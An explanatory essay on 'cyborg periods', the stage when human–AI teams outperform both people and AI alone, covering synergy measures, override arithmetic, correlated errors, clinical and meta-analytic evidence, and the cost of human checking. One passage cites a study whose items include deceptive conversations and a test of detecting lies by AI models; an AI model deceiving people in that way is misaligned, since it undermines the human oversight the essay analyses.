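# Can AI Overtake Human–AI Teams Quickly, or Skip the Team Stage Altogether?

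## What is a cyborg period, and when does it count as short or skipped?

A cyborg period is a stage in the automation of a field of work during which people using AI do better than either people or AI alone. The term comes from Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar's *Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Kulveit and Hadshar argued that AI overtakes people at different times in different domains, rather than in a single "AI transition", and that within one domain the change can come in two steps, with a cyborg period between them. The length of that period affects whether it is worth training people to work alongside AI in that domain, and how much time people have to steer the technology while they still contribute to it.

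### Three stages

In the human period, people clearly outperform AI and AI adds little, though it may start to help towards the end. The post's examples, as of 2023, were high-level decisions in organisations and alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths and weaknesses, so a team of both beats either alone. Kulveit and Hadshar put visual art, programming and trading in this period, and thought global supply chains had been in it for decades. In the AI period, AI outperforms people, a team does no better than AI alone, and the human contribution is "negligible to negative". Their examples were chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess).

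Kulveit and Hadshar wrote that some domains might never enter an AI period. In others, the cyborg period might be very brief, or the domain might go straight from the human period to the AI period. They did not say how many months or years would count as "brief", and they named no domain that had skipped the cyborg period. By their account, chess and Go both went through cyborg periods before their AI periods, although they cited no results from human–AI teams in Go.

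A jump is hard to establish after the fact. Strictly, it means that the best available team never beat both the person and the machine. If AI goes from useless to superior within a year, and nobody tests a team during that year, the record fits a short cyborg period just as well as a skipped one. Whether a period is "short" also depends on who has to respond. A software firm can easily change its tools in eighteen months, but a medical school needs far longer to change what it teaches.

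Management researchers use the same terms differently. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) sorted 244 consultants into "cyborgs", who worked with GPT-4 throughout the task, and "centaurs", who kept control and used it for selected parts. These terms describe how individuals work, and a domain in any of the three stages could contain both cyborgs and centaurs.

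### Person alone, AI alone, team

To place a domain in one of the stages, a researcher needs three measurements of the same task: how well a person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the two do together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, drew two comparisons from these. They speak of augmentation when the team beats the person alone, and of synergy when the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write the same definitions as differences. With P(H) for the person's score, P(A) for the AI's and P(H+A) for the team's:

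augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Synergy can never exceed augmentation, because the better of the two solo scores is at least as high as the person's. A team can therefore have large augmentation and negative synergy at the same time.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that produced both outcomes. The experimenters used the same screen layout and participant pool for several tasks. In each task, participants saw the case with an AI's prediction, and in some conditions they also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that kind. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both of the tasks below.

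| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

If the experimenters had measured only people and teams, teamwork would appear to have succeeded on both tasks. But on the hotel reviews, the team scored four points lower than the AI would have scored alone. On the bird task, the AI scored eight points lower than the people, so anyone comparing only those two scores might have rejected the AI, yet people who had its predictions were right nine times out of ten.

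Most published studies lack one of the three figures, the performance of the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used an automated pipeline to gather 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences in performance) from 420 papers on generative AI. Only 171 of them, under 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether the domain is in its cyborg period or already past it.

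*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) divides synergy into human augmentation, in which the team is right more often than the person alone, and "AI augmentation", in which the team is right more often than the AI alone. The difference between them matters more as AI improves. Once AI is ahead, a cyborg period ends when AI augmentation disappears. Human augmentation can keep growing for years afterward, because a person who relies on an improving AI does increasingly better than a person without one. Studies that track only human augmentation would then report growing benefits from teamwork even though the person no longer added anything.

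The team's score also depends on how the team works. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of doctors using ChatGPT for diagnosis. The team beat both doctors and ChatGPT, but only when ChatGPT gave the first diagnosis and the doctor gave the second opinion. With the order reversed, the team did worse than ChatGPT alone. An experimenter who had tried only the reversed order would have concluded that the cyborg period in that task was over. A team that beats both of its members proves that a cyborg period exists. Claims that a domain has skipped the period rest on weaker evidence, because a team's failure proves only that one arrangement failed.

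For some outcomes the comparison makes no sense. Ciancarini and Pareschi give the example of human learning. If the aim is for a student to understand more, there is no AI-alone score to compare with the student's, so a study can establish augmentation at most.

### The budget test

In a comment under the 2023 post, Tomáš Gavenčiak, a researcher in theoretical computer science and AI safety, proposed distinguishing the stages by how someone would spend $1,000 to get the best result on a project. In the human period, the best plan spends all of it on human labour. In the cyborg period, the best plan spends some on people and some on AI, and neither share would drop to zero even if its price changed about tenfold. In the AI period, the best plan spends all of it on AI, and moving the last dollar to people would make the result worse, either because the system loses capacity or because human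 input adds noise.

The tenfold condition excludes cases in which people or machines are used only because they are currently cheap. It also makes the definition of a cyborg period fairly strict, since both people and machines must be hard to do without.

The budget test and the synergy test can give different end dates for a cyborg period. Experimenters who measure synergy normally hold the AI fixed and add a person, whereas the budget test compares adding a person with spending the same money on more AI. A human expert might raise a system's accuracy by half a point, which counts as synergy, while the same money spent on extra computing would raise it by two points, which puts the domain in the AI period. In the same comment thread, a reader doubted that engines had made people obsolete in chess, and the reply was that extra hardware could probably replace whatever the human partner still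 contributed. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, reasons the same way in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She notes that a human–computer team can still draw against an engine if the person defers on every move, but the unaided engine easily wins more games per dollar, which puts such a tie in the AI period.

The opposite disagreement is also possible. If an AI outperforms every team but costs $5,000 per project, someone with $1,000 can't afford it, so the best split still includes people until the price falls.

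Gavenčiak suggested tracking the share of costs that goes to AI in quantitative trading, coding and advertising. These figures would be easier to get than results from controlled experiments. But the test is about the best way to split spending between people and AI, which may differ from what firms actually do. Firms that keep staff out of habit, or because a regulator requires it, would still appear to be in a cyborg period long after the best split had shifted to AI.

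### When AI is best and when people stop doing the work

Discussions of automation often conflate two transitions, one in the best split of work between people and AI and the other in the actual split. The performance transition is the date from which AI alone does the task at least as well as any team. The adoption transition is the date from which AI alone does most of the work in practice. Years can pass between them, and either can come first. For example, a firm may hand work to AI because it is cheap and good enough, even though a team would still do it better.

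Adoption of driverless taxis currently trails the technology. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Waymo is an example of a company that has working self-driving technology but still needs years to make most taxis driverless, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* claims more generally that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

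Slow adoption is easy to confuse with a performance transition that has not happened yet. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) discusses GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks from across the US economy. GPT-5.2 soon matched industry experts on the benchmark, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI thought at least part of the reason was that GDPval did not fully reflect the work it was meant to represent. If so, slow adoption alone does not explain the muted effects, because AI had matched experts on the benchmark's tasks but not in their jobs. The performance transition also requires AI to match experts who use the model, which is harder than matching experts who work without it.

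### Where a domain begins and ends

Much of the disagreement over whether a cyborg period is long or short comes from how broadly people define the domain. Choosing a chess move is a very narrow domain, with fixed rules and a clear result. Running a company includes hiring, pricing, negotiation and long-term planning, and in 2023 Kulveit and Hadshar still placed it in the human period. They acknowledged that each of their domains could be split into sub-domains that advance at different speeds, and they were unsure whether they had chosen the right level of detail.

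Whether we look at single tasks or whole jobs can determine whether the cyborg period is skipped or long. Suppose a job consists of three tasks. AI goes from useless to better than any team at one task in 2024, at another in 2027 and at the last in 2031, each time so abruptly that a team is never best at that task. All three tasks skip the cyborg period. But from 2024 to 2031, the best way to do the whole job is to give AI the tasks it has mastered and leave the others to people, so the job has a cyborg period of seven years. This assumes that the tasks are easy to separate. If they aren't, because explaining the case to a machine takes as long as dealing with it, people may keep doing the whole job until AI can do all of it, in which case the job skips the cyborg period too.

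People can also move to a different part of the work as machines improve. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe this in chess, where strong engines made a player's own skill at the board less important and selecting, configuring and tuning engines more important. They use the term "dynamic complementarity boundary" for the moving line between work where a team is best and work where the stronger member does as well alone. Whether people have dropped out can therefore depend on how the domain is defined. They may still contribute to preparing a set of engines for a tournament after they have stopped contributing to the choice of moves.

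Gavenčiak ran into the same difficulty with his budget. He pointed out that even artists and philosophers already used weak AI for some of their work, so an analyst has to draw an artificial line around the core of a project before asking where the money should go. He also noted that people who tell a well-behaved AI what they want remain a valuable part of the system, and he could not say whether that made it a cyborg period or an AI period. On a definition wide enough to include deciding what the work is for, some domains might therefore never enter an AI period.

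For a whole economic sector, the middle stage is wide enough to need its own markers. Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post defines three, based on what would happen to output if all the people disappeared. In farming, output would still fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can first produce something, however little, without anyone to operate them. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. Only supremacy corresponds to the AI period, so a sector could pass adequacy and parity and still be in its cyborg period. Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

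### Why a brief period could still be pivotal

Kulveit and Hadshar thought it possible, though not inevitable, that cyborg periods would be short, and argued that they could still be pivotal. By definition, teams during a cyborg period are more powerful than people were before it, so the people in those teams have more influence over what happens next. That could be good if they use their influence for coordination between rivals or for alignment research, and bad if it widens inequalities of power or they use it unwisely. The most important work on reducing the risk of catastrophe probably also falls in these periods, because people will have better tools and a clearer view of what very advanced AI looks like. The key decisions about where to deploy AI probably fall in them too. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course.

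That last step seemed true to them in general, but whether it holds for a particular domain probably depends on the order in which domains change over. If alignment research speeds up before the rest of AI research, people will have better safety methods when more powerful systems arrive, whereas in the reverse order the systems come first. The post therefore advises learning to work in human–AI teams now, in the sub-domains where automation is furthest along, because good workflows and interfaces take time to develop and a short period leaves little time to learn on the job.

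The argument is weaker for a domain that skips the team stage, because people there never get the extra power that makes the period valuable. They would have to rely on human–AI teams in other domains, or on preparations made while AI was still of little use.

How long people can still change course on deploying AI depends more on adoption than on performance. When AI first outperforms every human–AI team in some domain, people still have the authority they had before. They lose the ability to change course as they hand that authority to AI, or as rivals who have done so get ahead of them. Slow adoption could therefore give people some time to change course after the cyborg period, measured by performance, has ended.

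Extra power does not necessarily bring better judgement. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *The last era of human mistakes* (2024) covers much the same period, the years before AI advice becomes good enough to prevent foolish errors. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to be advancing rapidly then, while people make important decisions in a hurry. AI advice will be improving too, but wildly unprecedented situations are among the hardest to automate good advice for, and most of the decisions Kulveit and Hadshar had in mind arise in such situations.

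## When does a person still add something to a stronger AI?

There is a simple argument that a team can never do worse than its AI, since the person sees the AI's answer and can always accept it. A commenter under *Cyborg Periods* made this point about chess, arguing that an engine cannot dominate a human player who has the same engine, because the player can make whatever move it suggests.

The argument is correct for an ideal user. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who knows exactly how reliable they and the AI are, and how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's. This user never does worse by seeing the AI's answer, and outperforms the AI as long as they have relevant information that it lacks.

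However, a person who accepts every answer only ties with the AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can become more accurate by always following a more accurate AI, but that it is then unclear why a person should be involved, except for legal and ethical reasons. To beat the AI, the person must sometimes override it and be right. In the comments under the 2023 post, Gavenčiak similarly replied that if the person's advice is worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, the team gains only if it can recognise the other 0.1%, which may be hard to do reliably.

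### The override condition

Suppose an AI gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases. A person reviews every case, corrects a share c of the wrong answers, and spoils a share f of the right answers by overriding them. The team is right when the AI was right and the person left its answer alone, and also when the AI was wrong and the person corrected it:

team accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + ec

The AI alone has an accuracy of 1 − e. Subtracting that from the team's accuracy gives the team's gain:

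gain over the AI = ec − (1 − e)f

This is positive only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil, which means that

e > f / (c + f)

As the AI improves, the person has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, it gives nine right answers for every wrong one. To improve the results, the person must then correct a share of the wrong answers (c) that is more than nine times the share of right answers they spoil (f). At an error rate of 1%, c must be more than 99 times f, so a person who corrects half the errors must leave about 199 of every 200 right answers alone.

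*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* proves an equivalent condition for yes-or-no questions. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final answer differs from the AI's only where the person disagreed with it, then the team has synergy exactly when overrides are right more often than wrong. The paper uses psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly spots the algorithm's error. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. People do catch errors like this, but they also override the algorithm when it is right.

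### A long period and a skipped one

Two invented cases show how much depends on c and f. In both, people alone are right 80% of the time, and c and f stay fixed while the AI improves.

In the first illustration, the person corrects half of the AI's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly changes 2% of its right answers (f = 0.02).

| AI's error rate | AI alone | Team | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
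| 40% | 60% | 78.8% | Person (80%) |
| 20% | 80% | 88.4% | Team |
| 10% | 90% | 93.2% | Team |
| 5% | 95% | 95.6% | Team |
| 3% | 97% | 96.6% | AI |

The team overtakes the person when the AI's error rate falls below 37.5%, and loses its lead over the AI at about 3.8%. Between those points, the error rate halves about 3.3 times. The cyborg period therefore lasts about 16 years if errors halve every five years, 3.3 years if they halve every year, and 13 months if they halve every four months. About 2.4 of the 3.3 halvings come after the AI has overtaken the person, so an AI can be better than people long before it is better than teams.

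In the second illustration, the person corrects 30% of the AI's errors and spoils 20% of its right answers. The team's accuracy is then 80% minus half the AI's error rate, so it never exceeds the 80% that people reach alone. People alone are best until the AI's error rate falls to 20%, and the AI alone is best from then on. When the two are equally accurate, the team scores only 70%. Because the team is never the best option, there is no cyborg period, however slowly the AI improves.

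With c and f fixed, that moment of equality decides whether a period is skipped. In cases like these, an improving AI narrows the team's lead over the AI and widens its lead over the unaided person. A team that isn't ahead when the two are equal therefore trails the person before that point and the AI after it. If h is the accuracy of people alone, the AI's error rate at that point is 1 − h, and the override condition becomes

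c / f > h / (1 − h)

c must be more than four times f for people who are right 80% of the time, and more than nineteen times f for people who are right 95% of the time. All else equal, AI is therefore more likely to skip the team stage in work that people already do very well, because by the time it catches up with them, it makes few errors for them to correct.

### How often people correct and spoil answers

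*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* reports seven clinical studies in enough detail to calculate e, c and f. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. The fourth column of numbers below shows f/(c + f), the error rate that the AI must exceed for the team to beat it.

| Task | AI's error rate (e) | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers spoilt (f) | e must exceed | Team minus AI |
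|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 23.2% | −3.0 points |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30.0% | 29% | 17% | 37.8% | −3.6 points |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 16.5% | 49% | 16% | 25.2% | −5.6 points |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 19.2% | 39% | 10% | 20.1% | −0.5 points |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20.0% | 63% | 10% | 14.2% | +4.3 points |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27.1% | 42% | 5% | 11.6% | +7.3 points |
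| Spinal X-rays | 22.2% | 86% | 11% | 11.5% | +10.4 points |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the team did worse than the AI. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the team beat both. So none of these teams improved on an AI that was more accurate than the clinicians. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which teams on average did worse than the better of their two members.

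The knee MRI study shows why catching an AI's errors isn't enough to improve on it. The radiologists corrected two thirds of the AI's errors but were still less accurate than the AI, because they also rejected a fifth of its right answers, which outnumbered its errors four to one.

The paper attributes the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to intervene less and so miss its errors. But the counts suggest that these clinicians did worse than the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. In 249 cases, the AI was right and the radiologists' final answer was wrong. In 238 of these, the radiologists had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it after seeing the right one. They gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 21 cases. The other three failures have the same pattern. Asking the clinicians for their own diagnosis first may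 have encouraged this overconfidence. The AI was also simulated in all four studies, so the clinicians had no long experience with a real system.

If c and f stayed the same, halving the AI's errors once more would end the successful teams' lead on spinal X-rays and ulcerative colitis. Ending their lead on colorectal lesions would take about 1.2 halvings.

### Why the remaining errors are harder to catch

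In practice, c will probably fall rather than stay fixed. The easiest errors for developers to remove are the ones people notice, because people can report them and label the correct answers. The errors that remain are more often ones that people would make too.

Two related studies of people judging AI outputs and answering difficult questions fit this explanation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive conversations and records of AI agents at work. Groups of three people, voting without AI help, were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used tasks on which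 the AI had a much larger lead. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%, and people were right on only about 29% of the items that the AI got wrong. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people were right on a smaller share of the AI's errors where the AI was further ahead.

Those figures come from people who had not seen the AI's answer. When Shi and colleagues showed people Sonnet's three most likely answers, with a reason for each, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first and the right one lower on the list, people seldom chose the right one. On a test of detecting lies by AI models, they did so in 11% of such cases, although the experimenters had shuffled the answers and hidden the ranking. Xu and colleagues found that a similar list of two answers did raise people's accuracy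 on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of that gain came from people adopting right answers, and their accuracy did not rise significantly where the AI was wrong.

A fall in c can be worthwhile if f also falls enough. Shi and colleagues also tested a method in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts, filled in the answers it was sure of, and left the rest to people. People's accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong (c) fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, but the share of Gemini's right answers that they spoilt (f) also fell, from about 22% to 11%. Their overall accuracy was 64.5%, about one point above Gemini alone.

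In the first illustration, c is 0.5 when the AI's error rate is 20%. If c then halves each time the error rate halves, the team loses its lead at an error rate of about 8.6% instead of 3.8%. This shortens the period in which the team can beat an AI that is already better than people from 2.4 halvings of the error rate to 1.2.

People can get better at the work too, which raises c. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a series of fact-checking experiments in which the same raters returned for a third round. Their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their answers with the AI's according to confidence was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3%. But the AI assistance that had helped them before no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate.

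### Correlated errors

A person can correct an AI only if the two make different mistakes. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a doctor and an AI look for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Each detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one, with no result from the other, has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. Two flags might therefore justify treatment when one could not. If the doctor and the AI always made the same errors, the second flag would add nothing.

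*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) calculates how far accuracy and correlation limit the performance of a combination. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition systems classified 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories. A statistical model then merged the answers and confidence scores of a person and a machine, two people, or two machines. The correlation between the scores was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines.

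Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a machine's best partner is a person or a second machine. Across 320 comparisons, a person paired with a machine beat both two people and two machines only within a fairly narrow band, where the person and the machine had similar accuracy. A lower correlation between them would widen the band, but even at zero correlation, a large enough gap in accuracy would cancel the benefit. This test differs from the one for synergy and is closer to the budget test, since someone with money for one more partner could buy either.

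Their formula also covers the comparison with a single machine. Strength here means how clearly a person's or machine's scores separate the right category from the wrong ones. A weaker person can still add something useful if the ratio of their strength to the machine's is greater than the correlation between person and machine. At a correlation of 0.4, a person with half the machine's strength would still improve the result. This assumes that a statistical model combines the two sets of scores and weights each correctly. The clinicians in the seven studies had to work out the weights themselves, case by case.

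Amin and colleagues show what happens when people get the weights wrong through what they call correlation neglect. Their imperfect user ignores overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. A radiologist makes this mistake if she reads a scan, sees that an AI reading the same scan agrees, and becomes much more confident.

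The overlap determines how the best arrangement changes as the AI improves. The paper measures the quality of a signal by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors, and plots a case in which the person's own evidence is as precise as what everyone knows beforehand. With an overlap of 45%, the team is best from the start until the AI is about 1.5 times as precise as the person. With an overlap of 67%, a weak AI makes the person worse, and the team is best only while the AI's precision is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times the person's. Above 75%, the team is never best, so the best choice skips the team stage, switching from the person to the AI as soon as the AI is more precise.

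Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the domain and stays about the same from one AI model to the next, as long as the models keep using the same pool of evidence. If so, AI should skip the team stage more often where person and machine look at the same material, such as a board position or a scan, and less often where the person can examine the patient or talk to the client, though new sensors or records could later raise the overlap there. Nobody has yet measured overlap across many domains, so this remains a prediction.

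In this model, people stop adding something to a stronger AI only because they use its answers badly. An ideal user would always have something to add, so training and better interfaces can extend the cyborg period. This conclusion depends on leaving out the cost of the person's time.

Uncertainty about the AI can also delay the start of the period. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who doesn't know how good a new model is and wants to use it in a way guaranteed not to make the forecasts worse. If the AI's errors tend to run opposite to the forecaster's, giving the AI a small weight is always safe. If they tend to err in the same direction, the guarantee requires a more informative AI or a less accurate forecaster. Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's and found error correlations of 0.96 on a benchmark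 of real-world questions and 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science experiments. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task they tried turned a positive correlation negative. With a correlation near one, people might wait to use a new model until they have a track record for it, and by then a better model may be available.

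### Checking only some of the answers

The override condition assumes that the person reviews every answer. A team can do better if the person reviews only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI errs in 3% of cases overall, which ends the cyborg period in the first illustration, but can flag a tenth of its answers as doubtful and errs in 20% of those. A person with the same c and f who reviews only the flagged answers raises accuracy from 97% to 97.8%, while reviewing every answer would lower it to 96.6%. Good flags can therefore extend a cyborg period well beyond the point where reviewing every answer stops helping.

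Good flags are hard to get. In the fact-checking experiments, the AI's confidence was informative enough for a combination of human and AI answers to beat either alone. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, partly because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Shi and colleagues calculated that a perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either the people or Sonnet have it, would reach 78.0%, more than twelve points above Sonnet alone. They then tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each one, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, because the rules could not reliably identify the cases where people were right and the AI was wrong.

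Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, also proves that a team that only chooses between its members' answers cannot beat a perfect selector, which always picks the best of those answers. To do that, the team has to produce answers that no member proposed, for example by averaging two estimates or discovering something new in discussion. Beating a perfect selector is much harder than achieving synergy, which only requires beating both members, so the proof does not rule out synergy. Teams do sometimes find new answers. In the spinal X-ray study, 10 of the clinicians' 55 corrections came in cases where their first diagnosis and the AI's had both been wrong.

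### The cost of checking

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists the drawbacks of teams that a test for synergy leaves out: mental effort, slower decisions, training and continued monitoring. In the first illustration, these drawbacks would end the period early. Suppose each check takes five minutes. When the AI's error rate is 20%, checking 1,000 answers prevents a net 84 errors and takes about an hour of work per error prevented. When the rate is 5%, the same checking prevents a net six errors and takes about 14 hours for each. The team is still more accurate than the AI, but most employers would spend the money on something else unless the errors were very expensive.

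Ferrario and colleagues also point out that people can measure synergy only once they know the right answers. A person deciding whether to override the AI does not yet have that measurement. If the AI improves quickly, staff may keep checking its work for some time after their corrections have begun to do more harm than good, because they get the results late.

### Too fast to intervene, or too late to organise

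Even a person with excellent judgement can't correct a decision they have no time to review. If a system has to respond within a hundredth of a second, nobody can check its answer first, so c and f are both zero and the team is just the AI. Such domains skip the cyborg period for individual decisions, though people can still set limits beforehand and study failures afterwards.

Volume also limits what a person can add. If an AI produces 10,000 answers a day and a person has time to check 100, the team can gain at most a hundredth of what full checking would bring, unless good flags direct the person to the answers that most need checking. The faster the AI works, the smaller the share of its answers a person can check, even if each answer could wait for review.

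The team stage could also be skipped in practice because a good team takes time to build. According to *Cyborg Periods*, a team that combines two kinds of thinking needs an understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a way of dividing the problem, specialised workflows, good interfaces, and perhaps changes to the AI itself. Suppose all this takes 18 months. In the first illustration, with errors halving every five years, the team would still be useful for more than 14 years. With errors halving every four months, the whole period lasts 13 months, so the team would be ready about five months after the period ended, and no team in that domain would ever have beaten both the people and the AI.

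Practising in advance can shorten the delay, but people cannot learn a model's weaknesses until the model exists. They may also have to learn them again with each new model, and that won't take less time just because models arrive more often.

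## What do experiments comparing people, AI and teams show?

Experiments that measure people, AI and teams on the same task have mostly found that the team does better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. The main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported all three scores, and 74 of the 5,126 papers they initially found qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments had several groups of participants or scored performance in more than one way.

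### The average team

Experimenters score performance in many units, such as the percentage of right answers or the size of an error. To pool the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a multiple of the typical spread in scores:

g = J × (team's mean score − baseline's mean score) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. J, a correction factor slightly below 1, offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the team scored about five points higher.

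Compared with people alone, teams had a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. Compared with the better of the person and the AI, teams had a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On the test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the team would score 2.3 points lower than whichever member was better alone.

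The first figure, for teams' benefit over people alone, may be too high because smaller studies reported larger benefits, a common sign that disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign when comparing teams with their better member. They also expected any publication bias in this comparison to favour studies in which teams did well, so it is unlikely to explain why teams fell short.

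Results varied greatly between experiments. An estimated 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular task.

### When people were ahead, and when AI was

Much of that variation depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Teams beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI when it outperformed people (g = −0.54). Those latter teams still beat people working alone by 0.74, so adding the AI closed a little over half the gap between the people and the AI.

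As AI improves, a domain moves from the first group to the second. If every domain behaved like the average, each domain's cyborg period would end about when AI overtook people. That is much earlier than in the first illustration above, where the team kept its lead while the AI's error rate halved another 2.4 times.

But the average doesn't show exactly when the period ends, because the second group includes both AI systems that were barely ahead of people and others that were far ahead. Teams might keep a small lead for some time after AI overtakes people, then fall far enough behind to make the group's average negative. The method also makes teams look slightly worse when a person and an AI are about equally good. Luck then partly decides which one scores higher in an experiment, and the team is compared with that higher score.

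Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. Their example is the two tasks described earlier, where people alone were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews but better at classifying birds. The AI alone classified 73% of the birds correctly and the team 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they introduced any of their own. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the tasks also differed in other ways.

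Employers may not notice when their teams have passed this point. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work and recommends randomised comparisons of people, AI and teams.

### Decisions and creative work

Teams had a synergy of −0.27 on decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review was fake or real. On creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, synergy was +0.19. With only 34 comparisons, the creation result was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly higher than the decision result.

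Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit teams because such tasks mix different kinds of work. Making a good picture, for example, takes an idea, which a person may supply, and a lot of routine detail, which AI can fill in. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

Another possible explanation is that people were less far behind AI on creation tasks. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that generative AI outperformed people by a wide margin on decision tasks but performed about as well as people on creation tasks. If that explains the difference, teams could lose their advantage in creative work as AI improves.

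### Old systems and inexperienced teams

The 2024 meta-analysis has four limits as evidence about cyborg periods. Most of the AI systems in it predate today's language models. People nearly always made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Researchers also designed most of the tasks for their experiments, often using participants recruited online, who may work differently from experienced staff.

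*AutoAnalysis* removes the first limit by covering only generative AI, and its studies barely overlap with the earlier ones. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better member (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Newer AI has therefore not raised the average team above its better member. The two meta-analyses also don't show that teams are getting worse, because they cover different tasks and their confidence intervals overlap.

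AI agents found, screened and read the papers for *AutoAnalysis*, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper. It also checked the data from 30 papers and found no wrong figures.

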